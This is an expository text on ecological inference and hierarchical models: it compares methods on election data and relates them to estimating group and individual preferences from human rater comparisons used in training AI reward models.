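King's model handles two groups and two possible answers. With more of either, for example if raters can also answer "neutral", the truncated normal distribution becomes hard to compute. In 1999 King, Ori Rosen and Martin Tanner modelled the number of people instead of the fraction. Applied to raters, their model treats the choices in a batch of $N$ comparisons as $N$ independent draws, each with the same chance of favouring A:

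$$p = X\beta + (1-X)\,\omega.$$

Here $\beta$ is the underlying chance that a member of the group chooses A in that batch, and $\omega$ is the same chance for anyone else. In 2001 Rosen, Wenxin Jiang, King and Tanner extended the approach to any number of groups and answers. Their version remains popular, partly because the free software package eiPack includes it. The underlying chances have to satisfy the accounting identity only on average, which makes the calculations easier.

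Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that giving everyone in a batch the same chance of choosing A can overstate how much the total varies. In a constructed batch of 100 comparisons, one group makes 50 and always chooses A, and the other makes 50 and never does. The number of choices for A is always exactly 50. The count model treats all 100 choices as tosses of a fair coin, so its total typically differs from 50 by about five. The model's average is correct, but it treats a fixed difference between the groups as random variation.

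The 2001 model also draws the two groups' chances independently. If a vendor's instructions push all its raters towards A, a high $\beta$ should make a high $\omega$ more likely, but the model cannot represent that.

James Greiner and Kevin Quinn corrected both faults in 2009. Their model counts each group's choices separately, so two groups with fixed, opposite preferences produce a fixed total. It also converts the choice probabilities to log odds and gives them a joint normal distribution, which allows any correlation between groups. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that the main archive of R packages no longer carries Greiner and Quinn's software.

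### What the common distribution adds

A regression line gives two averages, while King's model estimates a pair of shares for every batch, keeps each pair within the Duncan–Davis bounds, and is often more precise when there are few batches. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a 2015 comparison by Justin de Benedictis-Kessner, who estimated Democratic registration by race in individual precincts. Goodman's regression was off by more than 68 percentage points on average. Cutting its estimates off at zero and 100% reduced the error to 25 points, and King's model and the 2001 count model reduced it to about 15. Most of the improvement came from ruling out impossible values, and an error of 15 points is still large.

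The gain is smaller for a group's overall average. If their shared assumption holds, King's model and Goodman's regression converge on the same answer as the number of batches grows. McCue (1999) therefore argued in *The Statistical Foundations of the "EI" Method* that King's approach might improve estimates for single precincts but probably not for the whole dataset.

That shared assumption is called coarsening completely at random, and it means that a group's average choice does not depend on the batch's mix or size. King's model draws each batch's pair of group averages from the same distribution, whatever the batch's group share. The count models, in their basic form, do the same with their own distributions. If religious raters choose differently in mostly religious batches than in other batches, all of these models fit the wrong distribution.

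McCartan and Kuriwaki measured the consequences in 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 precincts each. Three covariates influenced both the precincts' group mix and the groups' behaviour. The behaviour otherwise followed King's truncated normal distribution, which should have favoured his method.

| Method | Typical error, percentage points | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression, no covariates | 5.4 | 31% |
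| King's model, no covariates | 5.1 | 22% |
| Goodman's regression with covariates | 1.4 | 86% |
| King's model with covariates | 1.6 | 74% |
| Doubly robust estimator with covariates | 1.3 | 99% |

Adding the covariates reduced the error by more than two thirds, but replacing regression with King's model hardly changed it. The 2001 count model had a larger error than either of those methods, and adding covariates raised its error from 6.4 to 8.3 points.

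### The dispute over King's claims

King acknowledged in 1997 that consistent estimates of the hill require the group's share to be unrelated to $b$ and $w$ on average. He argued that the final estimates could be accurate even when this condition fails, because the bounds limit how wrong they can be. In 250 precincts of a Pennsylvania state senate district, the bounds alone put turnout among non-Hispanic residents between 29.5% and 36.5%, so a false assumption could do little harm to that estimate. The bounds for Hispanic residents ran from 0.1% to 43.7%, so the estimate for them depends far more on the model.

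King also offered diagnostics, as well as extensions for cases where the assumption fails. He tested the method on data with known answers, including voter registration by race in 275 Southern counties and poverty by sex in 3,187 small areas of South Carolina. He reported accurate estimates and correct measures of uncertainty, but warned that no method would be precisely accurate every time.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009) disagreed in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a review first published in 1998. In their own test data, King's estimates were far from the truth and close to those of ecological regression, and his diagnostics were unreliable. The neighborhood model, which assumes that all groups within a precinct behave alike, was more accurate.

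King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood or misrepresented earlier work, his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. According to McCue, he also questioned their motives for promoting the neighborhood model and used simulated examples to argue that they had misapplied his diagnostics. The reviewers answered that King had refused to share data first, and offered evidence that they had used the diagnostics correctly.

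Freedman and colleagues were more measured in *Rejoinder to King*, also reprinted in 2009. They wrote that King's method works if its assumptions hold but fails on some datasets, and that the diagnostics do not identify which ones. The simulations by McCartan and Kuriwaki support the first point, since the method's intervals were usually wrong when it omitted relevant covariates. The success of the neighborhood model is weaker evidence, because a model that assumes no difference between groups within a precinct will do well where such differences are small but cannot detect them where they are large.

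### Party registration in North Carolina

North Carolina publishes each registered voter's race, party and precinct. Kuriwaki and McCartan added up the records of 5.1 million voters in 2,465 precincts, gave only the totals to each method, and compared the estimates with the records. The table shows the percentage of each group registered as Democrats.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Black minus White |
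|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5 | 73.8 | 33.2 | 54.3 |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5 | 84.8 | 8.1 | 67.3 |
| 2001 count model | 17.8 | 83.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 |
| King's model | 13.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 72.0 |
| Doubly robust estimator with covariates | 17.6 | 84.2 | 28.7 | 66.6 |

All four methods correctly found a large gap between Black and White voters, but they exaggerated it by 11 to 18 points. Adding covariates for education, income, age, population density and distance to a large city or university brought the estimated gap about 5 points closer to the truth than King's model did, but less than a point closer than plain regression did. The covariates helped much more with Hispanic voters.

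Kuriwaki and McCartan trace part of the exaggeration to where people live. Black voters are more likely to register as Democrats in precincts with many Black residents than in mixed ones. Only 17 precincts are more than 90% Black, but these and similar precincts largely determine the regression line's value at 100% Black. The line therefore describes Black voters in heavily Black precincts better than it describes Black voters in general. Distance to a city explains some of the variation, but adjusting for it may leave too little difference in racial mix between precincts to help much.

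For Hispanic voters, the methods had to extrapolate even further, because no precinct is more than 27% Hispanic. Using the same totals, Goodman's regression estimated that 8% were registered Democrats, and King's model estimated 86%. King's model also treats each party separately, so its estimates for a group need not add up to 100%. Its estimates for Hispanic Democrats, Republicans and unaffiliated voters total 114%.

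The count model's estimates depended heavily on how it categorized Libertarians, who are 0.6% of registered voters. The estimates in the table come from a version that combines them with unaffiliated voters. When Kuriwaki and McCartan made Libertarians a separate fourth category, the estimate of Democratic registration fell from 83% to 42% among Black voters and rose from 18% to 28% among White voters. The estimated gap between the groups shrank from 65.5 points to 14.5, a far larger change than switching between the other methods produced.

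Covariates can work much better when they capture why members of a group differ. McCartan and Kuriwaki ran a similar test in 1,759 precincts around Miami, where Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters are of Cuban origin, 40% of registered Hispanic voters are Republicans, against 24% elsewhere. Regression without covariates overestimated Republican registration by 9 points among both White and Hispanic voters. The doubly robust estimator, which used Cuban origin and many other covariates, reduced the error to 2 points for White voters and 0.4 points for Hispanic voters. Its estimates for individual precincts were typically off by 7 points for White voters, 10 for Hispanic voters and 14 for Asian voters, a much smaller group.

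### Split tickets

Some American voters split their tickets, choosing one party's candidate for president and the other party's for the House of Representatives. Precinct totals show how many votes each candidate received but not how many people split their tickets. Kuriwaki and McCartan had anonymous records of complete ballots from the 2020 election, so they could check estimates for 63 congressional districts. Among people who voted for a major party's presidential candidate, 5.2% chose the other party for the House.

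In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters supported the Republican House candidate, Mike Gallagher. The regression line estimated 9%, and it implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters supported Gallagher. Across the 63 districts, every method tended to underestimate ticket splitting. The count model was 2 to 3 points too low in more than half of them, which is a large error when only about one voter in twenty splits a ticket. King's model had a smaller average error.

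The cause resembles the one in North Carolina. Biden's and Trump's voters were both least likely to split their tickets in precincts where almost everyone voted for their candidate. Those precincts, which are closest to 0% and 100%, have the most influence on the regression line. Covariates improved the regression estimates only modestly. All but one, the precinct's presidential vote, described whole counties rather than precincts. A more fundamental problem is that if loyalty depends on the partisan mix itself, adjusting for the mix removes the variation that the method needs.

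### What to expect from batches of raters

The tests used voters, but the same error would occur with raters if members of a group hold stronger views in batches where the group is large. In a constructed example, everyone outside the group chooses A half the time. Group members choose it 61% of the time in a batch where they make 20% of the comparisons, and 73% of the time in a batch of equal size where they make 60%. The pooled shares are 52.2% and 63.8%. Over both batches, the group's true share is 70%, 20 points above everyone else's. The line through the two pooled shares puts the group at 75% and everyone else at 46%, a gap of 29 points, even though everyone else chose A half the time in both batches.

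If batches come from different countries, and religious raters hold firmer preferences in more religious countries, an estimate from the totals would probably overstate the difference between religious and secular raters. The opposite error is also possible, as with the Wallace vote in North Carolina.

Ticket splitting has an even closer counterpart in preference data. Suppose the same raters judge two pairs of responses, one medical and one legal, and the developer stores only each batch's totals. The fraction who prefer the cautious reply in the medical pair corresponds to Biden's vote share, and the fraction who prefer it in the legal pair corresponds to the House vote. The developer wants to estimate how many raters are cautious about medicine but not about law. If raters are most consistent in batches where nearly all or almost none of them are cautious, the estimate will be too low,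 and the raters will seem to form two consistent camps even though many have mixed preferences.

A narrow interval does not rule out these errors. In North Carolina, King's model gave a standard error of 1.1 points for Hispanic Democratic registration, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 88%, but the true figure was 33%. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that remains if the model's assumptions hold, so with thousands of precincts it is narrow even when the estimate is wrong. Adding more batches of the same kind would narrow the interval further without correcting the estimate.

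Developers who use a count model should also be careful with rare answers such as "both responses are bad". With little extra effort, they can fit the model twice, once with the rare answer as its own category and once with it merged into another. If the other estimates change a lot, that is a reason to distrust both versions, though agreement would not show that either is right.

In *Exit Polling and Racial Bloc Voting*, Greiner and Quinn (2010) combine precinct totals with an exit poll. They write that most researchers consider individual-level data the best remedy for the lack of identification. The equivalent for preference data is a sample of comparisons that records which rater made each one. The sample should include mixed batches as well as homogeneous ones, because the error in both election tests came from differences between mixed and homogeneous areas.

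## Hierarchical models when each rater's choices are linked

If a dataset labels all of a rater's comparisons with the same identifier, an analyst can see, for example, that one person chose the concise answer in 40 of 50 pairs and another in 10. A hierarchical model still assumes that raters' preferences come from a common distribution, as King's model does for precincts. But here the analyst can use each rater's own choices to correct the estimate of that rater's preferences, and those choices have more influence as the number of comparisons grows.

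### Partial pooling

Suppose every pair contains a concise answer and a longer one, and an analyst wants to know how often a particular rater would choose the concise one. After five comparisons, the rater's own share depends heavily on luck. The population average is precise but ignores the rater. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat p = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar y + \frac{k}{n+k}\,p_0.$$

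Here $\bar y$ is the fraction of the rater's $n$ choices that went to the concise answer, $p_0$ is the population average, and $k$ is the weight given to the population average, measured in comparisons.

In a constructed example, $p_0$ is 50% and $k$ is 10, as if every rater had made ten extra comparisons and chosen the concise answer in five. One rater chose it in 4 of 5 real comparisons, so the estimate is $(4+5)/(5+10) = 60\%$. Another chose it in 40 of 50, so the estimate is $(40+5)/(50+10) = 75\%$. Both raters chose it 80% of the time, but the second estimate is closer to 80% because it is based on more comparisons. If raters' true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, the first estimate has a standard error of 12 percentage points and the second of 6.

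The analyst can estimate $k$ from the data. It equals the average variance of a single choice within a rater, divided by the variance between raters' true rates. A $k$ of 10 with an average of 50% means that true rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If raters did not differ, their shares out of five comparisons would still have a standard deviation of 22 points by chance. With the differences in this example, that standard deviation would be 26 points, and the analyst can use the excess to estimate how much raters differ. The analyst cannot estimate $k$ from anonymous comparisons, because they do not determine how much raters persistently disagree.

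Identifiers add little if raters seldom return. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. With a $k$ of 10, an average user's own choices would carry only about a fifth of the weight in their estimate.

Linking choices to raters also lets an analyst estimate how much evidence the data provide about a group. If 20 raters from the example population make 50 comparisons each, their 1,000 choices provide about as much information on the population's average as one choice each from 183 people. An analyst who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a standard error less than half the correct size.

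### Raters with unusual values

Partial pooling biases estimates most for raters who differ from the average and have made few comparisons. For a rater in the same constructed population who truly prefers the concise answer 90% of the time, the estimate will average 63% after five comparisons and 83% after 50. For a rater whose true rate is 50%, the estimate is correct on average from the first comparison.

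The individual estimates also make raters look more alike than they are. With five comparisons per rater, the estimates have a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 15 for the true rates and 26 for the raw shares. An analyst who wants the distribution of values should therefore report the model's fitted distribution rather than a chart of the individual estimates.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies partial pooling to 1,394 raters in PRISM, who scored responses from 0 to 100. For each rater, the method fits a straight line that converts a shared reward model's score into that rater's score. It then pulls the line's slope and baseline towards those of the population. The typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with partial pooling.

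Partial pooling beat the single line once a rater had supplied five ratings, while separate lines needed 20 ratings to match it. With about three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the single line. Overall, partial pooling helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Raj notes that it adjusts estimates most for raters with few ratings, which could systematically distort estimates for under-represented populations if their members rate less. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when rare, extreme views matter.

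Most of the improvement came from learning each rater's baseline, or how generously they score. That part of the gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. The adjustment did not help predict which of two responses a rater would prefer. Accuracy was 68.3% with or without it, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. Raters can thus differ in a stable, predictable way that has nothing to do with their values.

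### Small groups and census counts

Pulling every rater's estimate towards one average wastes information if the analyst knows the rater's country, age or religion. Multilevel regression with poststratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced in 1997, uses such traits to estimate opinion in small groups. Political scientists often use it to estimate opinion in each American state from a national survey.

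The method needs individual records that link each person's answer to their traits. It also needs population counts for every combination of those traits, usually from a census. The first step is a regression that predicts the answer from the traits. The effects of the different countries come from a common distribution, so the model pulls a country with few respondents towards what it would expect of similar countries. The second step predicts the answer $\hat p_c$ for each combination $c$, such as religious Brazilians over 60, and weights the predictions by the population counts $N_c$:

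$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_c N_c\,\hat p_c}{\sum_c N_c}.$$

In a hypothetical example, only four raters are religious Brazilians over 60, and one of them prefers response A. The regression uses data from other religious raters, other Brazilians and other older people to predict that 70% of the group prefer A. If that prediction gets the same weight as ten raters, the estimate for the group is $(7+1)/(10+4) = 57\%$. Partial pooling towards an overall average of 50%, with the same weight, would have given 43%.

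The second step is a form of standardisation that uses population counts as fixed weights, so it corrects for a pool with too many raters of one kind. When each rater makes many comparisons, the regression also needs a term for each rater, so that one busy rater's tastes are not attributed to a whole group.

In 2009 Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared this method with simply splitting national surveys by state. They found it generally more accurate, especially with small samples, and found that one large national survey could be enough for good state estimates. In 2013 Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested it on a wider range of opinions and found that its accuracy varied substantially. It did well when opinion differed clearly between states and the state-level predictors explained those differences. When the predictors are poor, the estimates miss what is distinctive about a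 small state, because a sample of ordinary size has too few people there to correct the model.

Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Gelman used the method to study the 2012 presidential election with a very unrepresentative sample of Xbox users, 93% of whom were men. The adjusted estimates were still in line with those of leading poll analysts. The researchers knew a lot about the respondents, including their party and previous vote. The method assumes that, within each combination of traits, people in the sample resemble those outside it, which may not be true of people who work for a data vendor. A developer may also have no suitable counts, because no census covers the users of an AI system.

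The main difference from models fitted only to totals is that the estimates keep getting more precise as data accumulate. In the constructed batch of religious and secular raters, King's model left an interval from 56% to 89% for the religious raters' share, however many totals the analyst had. If the records showed which group made each choice, the analyst could estimate that share with a standard error of about 7 points from 100 independent comparisons, and 0.7 points from 10,000. The common distribution affects a group's estimate most when the group is small, and less as the group's own data grow.

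### Sorting raters into types

An analyst may not know which traits matter, or may not have recorded any. Chidambaram and colleagues instead assume that every rater belongs to one of $K$ hidden types. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, infers the types from the raters' choices. It starts with $K$ copies of a language model and alternates between two steps.

The first step calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each type. For rater $i$ and type $k$, it is

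$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the type's share of raters and $P_k$ is the probability that the type's model gives to the rater's $j$-th choice. The second step sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all raters. It then retrains each type's model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater's by the probability that the rater belongs to that type. The retrained models lead to new probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

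In a constructed example, two types of rater are equally common. The first type chooses the concise answer 80% of the time, and the second chooses it 20% of the time. A rater who makes one concise choice has an 80% chance of belonging to the first type. After 4 concise choices out of 5, that chance is 98%, so the model predicts the rater will choose the concise answer 79% of the time. Partial pooling gave 60% for the same record because it assumed most raters are close to the average.

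Assuming two types can cause larger errors with more data. Suppose a rater chose the concise answer in 26 of 50 comparisons. Partial pooling estimates the rater's rate at 52%. The two-type model assigns a 94% probability that the rater is the first type and predicts a rate of 76%, because neither type describes a rater who chooses the concise answer about half the time. Retraining may change the two types' rates but cannot add a third type.

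EM-DPO also assumes that a rater's type is unrelated to the prompts the rater sees. The probability of seeing each prompt then cancels out of the formula, leaving only the choices as evidence of type. As with three-way choices, the assumption is doubtful when raters write their own prompts.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated raters. In one test, 1,500 raters each answered 32 questions according to national polling percentages for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. The researchers then used the best resulting model for each country. Accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, against 73.0% for a single pooled model and 74.0% for models trained with the raters' countries known. Compared with the pooled model, accuracy was higher for Britain, the smallest group, and for Pakistan, but lower for Indonesia and Mexico. In all four countries, the selected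 models gave the chosen responses a wider margin over the rejected ones than the pooled model did.

### Sharing features between raters

Other methods place raters on a continuum. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe each rater's reward function as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b}\,\phi_b(x,y).$$

All raters' comparisons help train the shared functions $\phi_b$, while the weights $w_{u,b}$ are specific to rater $u$. This is called a low-rank model because, given the shared functions, $B$ numbers per rater determine the full table of every rater's score for every response. For a new rater, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights. The method comes from recommender systems, which use the ratings of many customers to predict what one of them will like.

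Sharing features greatly reduces the number of weights to fit for each rater. The reward model in the LoRe experiments represents each response by 4,096 numbers, and one person's choices are far too few to fit a separate weight for each. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar model and fits a new rater by logistic regression on a few dozen pairs. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove that sharing features reduces the data needed if raters' weights are diverse enough to reveal every feature.

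Shared features can help small groups as well as individuals. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) assumes that the developer knows each rater's group. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. With a separate reward model for each group, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. The paper's method reduces this problem by learning common features from both groups and estimating only the mixture weights separately.

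The shared functions limit which values the model can represent. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so a rater's score for a response lies between the lowest and highest of the shared scores. If all the shared functions reward caution, the model cannot represent someone who dislikes it. Allowing negative weights would solve that problem, but no weights can represent a concern that is missing from the features.

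Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed a forerunner of these models, variational preference learning, in 2024. A neural network called an encoder takes some of a rater's choices and returns a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the rater. The reward model takes these numbers as input along with the response. Training penalises distributions that are far from a common starting distribution. The method therefore pools partially, and a rater with little evidence should stay near the common distribution.

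In practice, the description can end up containing nothing about the rater. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by reversing all of a rater's choices to create an imaginary rater with opposite preferences. If the encoder returns the same description for both, the reward model's predictions don't depend on who the rater is. The encoder told two types of rater apart on a simple dataset about pets, but in other cases it gave opposite raters the same description.

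*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The model estimates the rater's position from each comparison, along with a variance. It then averages these positions, giving more weight to those with smaller variances, and derives the mixture weights from the result. It can therefore distinguish a rater with one clear style from a rater whose choices point in several directions. LoRe would return a single set of weights for each, with no measure of uncertainty.

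### Results on new raters

Two studies, the LoRe paper and *One Adapts to Any* (2026), tested shared-feature models on real raters whose data they had not used to train the shared functions. *One Adapts to Any* introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which learns common starting weights and adjusts them by one training step for each new rater. One small step cannot move the weights far, so the method also resembles partial pooling.

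Both studies used PRISM and a dataset in which raters chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted new raters' choices.

| Study and dataset | Examples per new rater | Pooled model | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe (2025), PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| *One Adapts to Any* (2026), PRISM | about 3 | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
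| LoRe (2025), Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% | – |
| *One Adapts to Any* (2026), Reddit summaries | 50 | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |

In its own study, LoRe gained ten points on PRISM from about four comparisons per rater. When the 2026 study *One Adapts to Any* reran LoRe on the same dataset, LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model. Both studies averaged results over 20 random divisions of the raters, and the results typically varied by about one point between divisions, so chance does not explain the eight-point difference in LoRe's accuracy. The second result is the safer guide, because none of the other existing personalised methods in the 2026 study beat the pooled model by more than 0.3 points on new PRISM raters. Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit with a newer set of text features, but the features may account for part of that improvement.

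The Reddit figures come from models trained on 100 comparisons from each of 20 other raters. With 150 comparisons per rater, LoRe's lead in its own study fell from 6.2 points to 2.4, mainly because the pooled model improved. Some of the original lead may have come from a weak pooled model.

The gains on PRISM may be small because there are few comparisons per rater. If the population average counts as much as ten comparisons, three from the rater should make up less than a quarter of the estimate. On Reddit, 50 comparisons from the rater would make up more than four fifths, yet the gain in the 2026 study was only about one point. Perhaps raters mostly agree on what makes a good summary, or the shared functions don't capture what raters disagree about.

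Simulated raters give much better results. Bose and colleagues created 1,000 new raters with nine comparisons each, whose preferences were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. Where the raters differed most, accuracy rose from 86.4% with the pooled model to 93.3% with LoRe. But these raters' preferences had exactly the form LoRe assumes, and they chose without error. The test shows that LoRe can recover such preferences from nine comparisons, but it doesn't show that real people have preferences of this form.

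### What a recovered type means

A type is a cluster of raters whose choices one model predicts better than the others do. Calling a type "religious" or "cautious" is a further inference, because values aren't the only influence on choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* lists several others, including the task, the rater's expertise and how urgently the rater needs an answer. An expert and a novice can have the same political and moral values and still consistently prefer different explanations.

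Models that describe raters in words also mix these influences. *P-GenRM* (2026) evaluates responses on dimensions that include openness and sensitivity, but also structure, depth and nuance, which could simply describe a taste in writing.

A preference for a style can also look like a value when the two are correlated in the data. For example, if replies that affirm the user's faith are usually longer than secular ones, a type of rater that chooses them might consist of religious people or of people who like long replies. More comparisons of the same kind would give stronger evidence that the type exists, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right. Comparing short faith-affirming replies with long secular ones would help distinguish the two.

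Careless raters can form a type of their own. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models in which all raters share one reward function but follow it with different consistency:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

A rater with $\beta_i$ near zero chooses almost at random, perhaps because they are inattentive or because the responses seem equally good to them. According to the survey, a rater may also be reliable on some prompts and not on others, which a single $\beta_i$ cannot represent.

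A negative $\beta_i$ is harder to interpret. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that one model of unreliable crowd workers is effectively a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with rewards $r$ and the other with $-r$. A model of two groups with opposite values would have the same form, so we cannot use the formula to distinguish people who misread the instructions and picked the worse response from people who sincerely preferred it. Questions with an obvious right answer could help, since confused raters should get those wrong too.

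Topic is especially hard to separate from preference in PRISM. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that PRISM's raters do not share prompts, so a model may learn what each rater asked about instead of what the rater wanted. If questions about religion and questions about cooking get different kinds of responses, the people who ask them could make different choices even if they would all have chosen alike on the same prompts. Giving raters of every type the same prompts would test whether their preferences differ.

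### How many types

The analyst also chooses the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues did this by measuring how much higher the models scored chosen responses than rejected ones on held-out data. They settled on four types for both of their datasets, although they had generated one dataset from three personalities. Prediction accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of types changed. They acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum but defend types as a useful approximation.

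In a constructed population, raters' rates of choosing the concise answer are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, and each rater makes very many comparisons. A fitted two-type model would have types at 30% and 70%. A four-type model would have them at about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and would predict held-out choices better. Adding more types would improve the predictions further, so the best-fitting number would depend on how much data the analyst had, even though the population contains no distinct types.

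Some conclusions hardly depend on the number of types, $K$. In this example, both models estimate the average at 50%. The estimated standard deviation between raters is 20 points with two types and 22 with four, and the true value is 23. An analyst could report those estimates with some confidence, but a claim that raters fall into two camps would come from the choice of $K$.

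## How well group membership predicts a single rater's choices

A group's average preference can be a weak guide to what one member will choose, even when the difference between groups is almost certainly real. In a hypothetical population, half of the raters are religious and half are secular. Religious raters choose the reply that affirms the user's faith 60% of the time, and secular raters choose it 40% of the time. With one choice from each of 1,000 raters per group, this 20-point gap would be about nine times its standard error, so it would almost certainly be real. Yet guessing each choice from whether the rater is religious would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

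In the notation of the accounting identity, group membership explains this fraction of the variance in individual choices:

$$R^2 = \frac{X(1-X)(b-w)^2}{T(1-T)}.$$

Here that figure is 4%. More raters would make the estimate of the gap more certain but would not raise the 4%. If both groups lean the same way, knowing a rater's group may not improve the guesses at all. For example, when religious raters choose A 80% of the time and secular raters choose it 70% of the time, the best guess for every rater is A.

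A group's average is a good guide to each member's choice only if it is close to zero or 100%. Almost no Black voters in the South supported George Wallace in 1968, so guessing that a particular Black voter there had not supported him would nearly always be right.

A rater's own earlier choices soon become more useful than the group's average. Suppose raters' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group in the constructed population. Knowing one of a rater's earlier choices then reduces the squared error in estimating that rater's rate as much as knowing the rater's religion does. Knowing five reduces it almost three times as much.

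*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' traits only weakly predicted their harm ratings. In the study, 100 Americans rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten of 13 traits were significant predictors. More educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ratings, and people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ones. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% with interactions between them, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

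Even the statistical significance is less secure than it looks, because the model had a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each rater. It therefore treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effects of that person's traits. With only 100 raters, 13 traits unrelated to harm would still explain about 13% of the differences between raters' averages by chance.

### Predicting labels from traits

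The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that individuals behave as their group does on average. The idea goes back to Robinson's work on correlations. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing a rater's group improves predictions of that rater's labels. They used 22,360 social media comments, which 5,002 American raters had labelled as toxic or not. Most comments had five raters, and each rater labelled 22 comments on average.

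The basic model had a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third used groups of the same sizes but assigned raters to them at random.

The real groups did not significantly improve on either alternative. The table shows the results for gender as F1 scores out of 100, with the toxic and non-toxic labels weighted equally.

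| Raters | No groups | Real gender groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |

This was a hard test for group membership because the basic model had already learned from about 17 of each rater's labels. Traits could only help explain choices that those labels did not.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested a model's predictions for raters whose labels it had never seen. They combined five datasets with a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 Americans, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. About four raters judged each text for sentiment, while nearly all 104 safety raters judged each conversation, and the other datasets fell in between. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each label from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age,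 gender, race and education, or the text plus the rater's ID number.

When the model had been trained on other labels by the same raters, including the raters' traits improved its predictions a little, and including their identification numbers improved them much more. Adding traits to the identification numbers made no substantial difference. For new raters, traits hardly helped.

The traits had helped with familiar raters mainly because some of them had a combination of traits that nobody else shared. For those raters, a description such as "Asian woman aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree" would identify a single person. The traits did not consistently help with raters who had common combinations. A developer who tested such a model only on familiar raters could wrongly conclude that it had learned how groups judge texts, when it had learned to recognise individuals.

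Findings conflict on whether raters' identification numbers improve predictions. In 2023 Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that adding raters' traits improved predictions, but adding identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest future research into whether differences between datasets and models explain the conflict.

Knowing a rater's traits can improve predictions a lot when the questions are political. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained models on half of the raters in a dataset and predicted the ratings of the other half. On 77 questions from an American opinion survey with about 10,000 respondents, political affiliation was highly predictive. In datasets on hate speech (864 raters) and toxic conversations (160 raters), demographic traits added little. Examples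 of a rater's own past ratings improved predictions in all four of the large datasets in the study.

Sorensen and colleagues also clustered raters by descriptions of their values, which a language model had inferred from their ratings. For the toxic conversations, two clusters preserved 60% of the predictive information in the raters' past ratings. Raters may therefore fall into a few groups that are hard to identify from age, gender and race.

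### Differences between countries and populations

PRISM, which contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, shows differences between regions. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) ranked 21 language models by how often participants rated each one above another. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

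These rankings are noisy, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different results. PRISM's participants also used different prompts, and their topics varied by demographic group. Older participants, for instance, discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did. The researchers balanced the types of conversation, but this removes only part of the problem. They also found that ratings differed even among people who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists.

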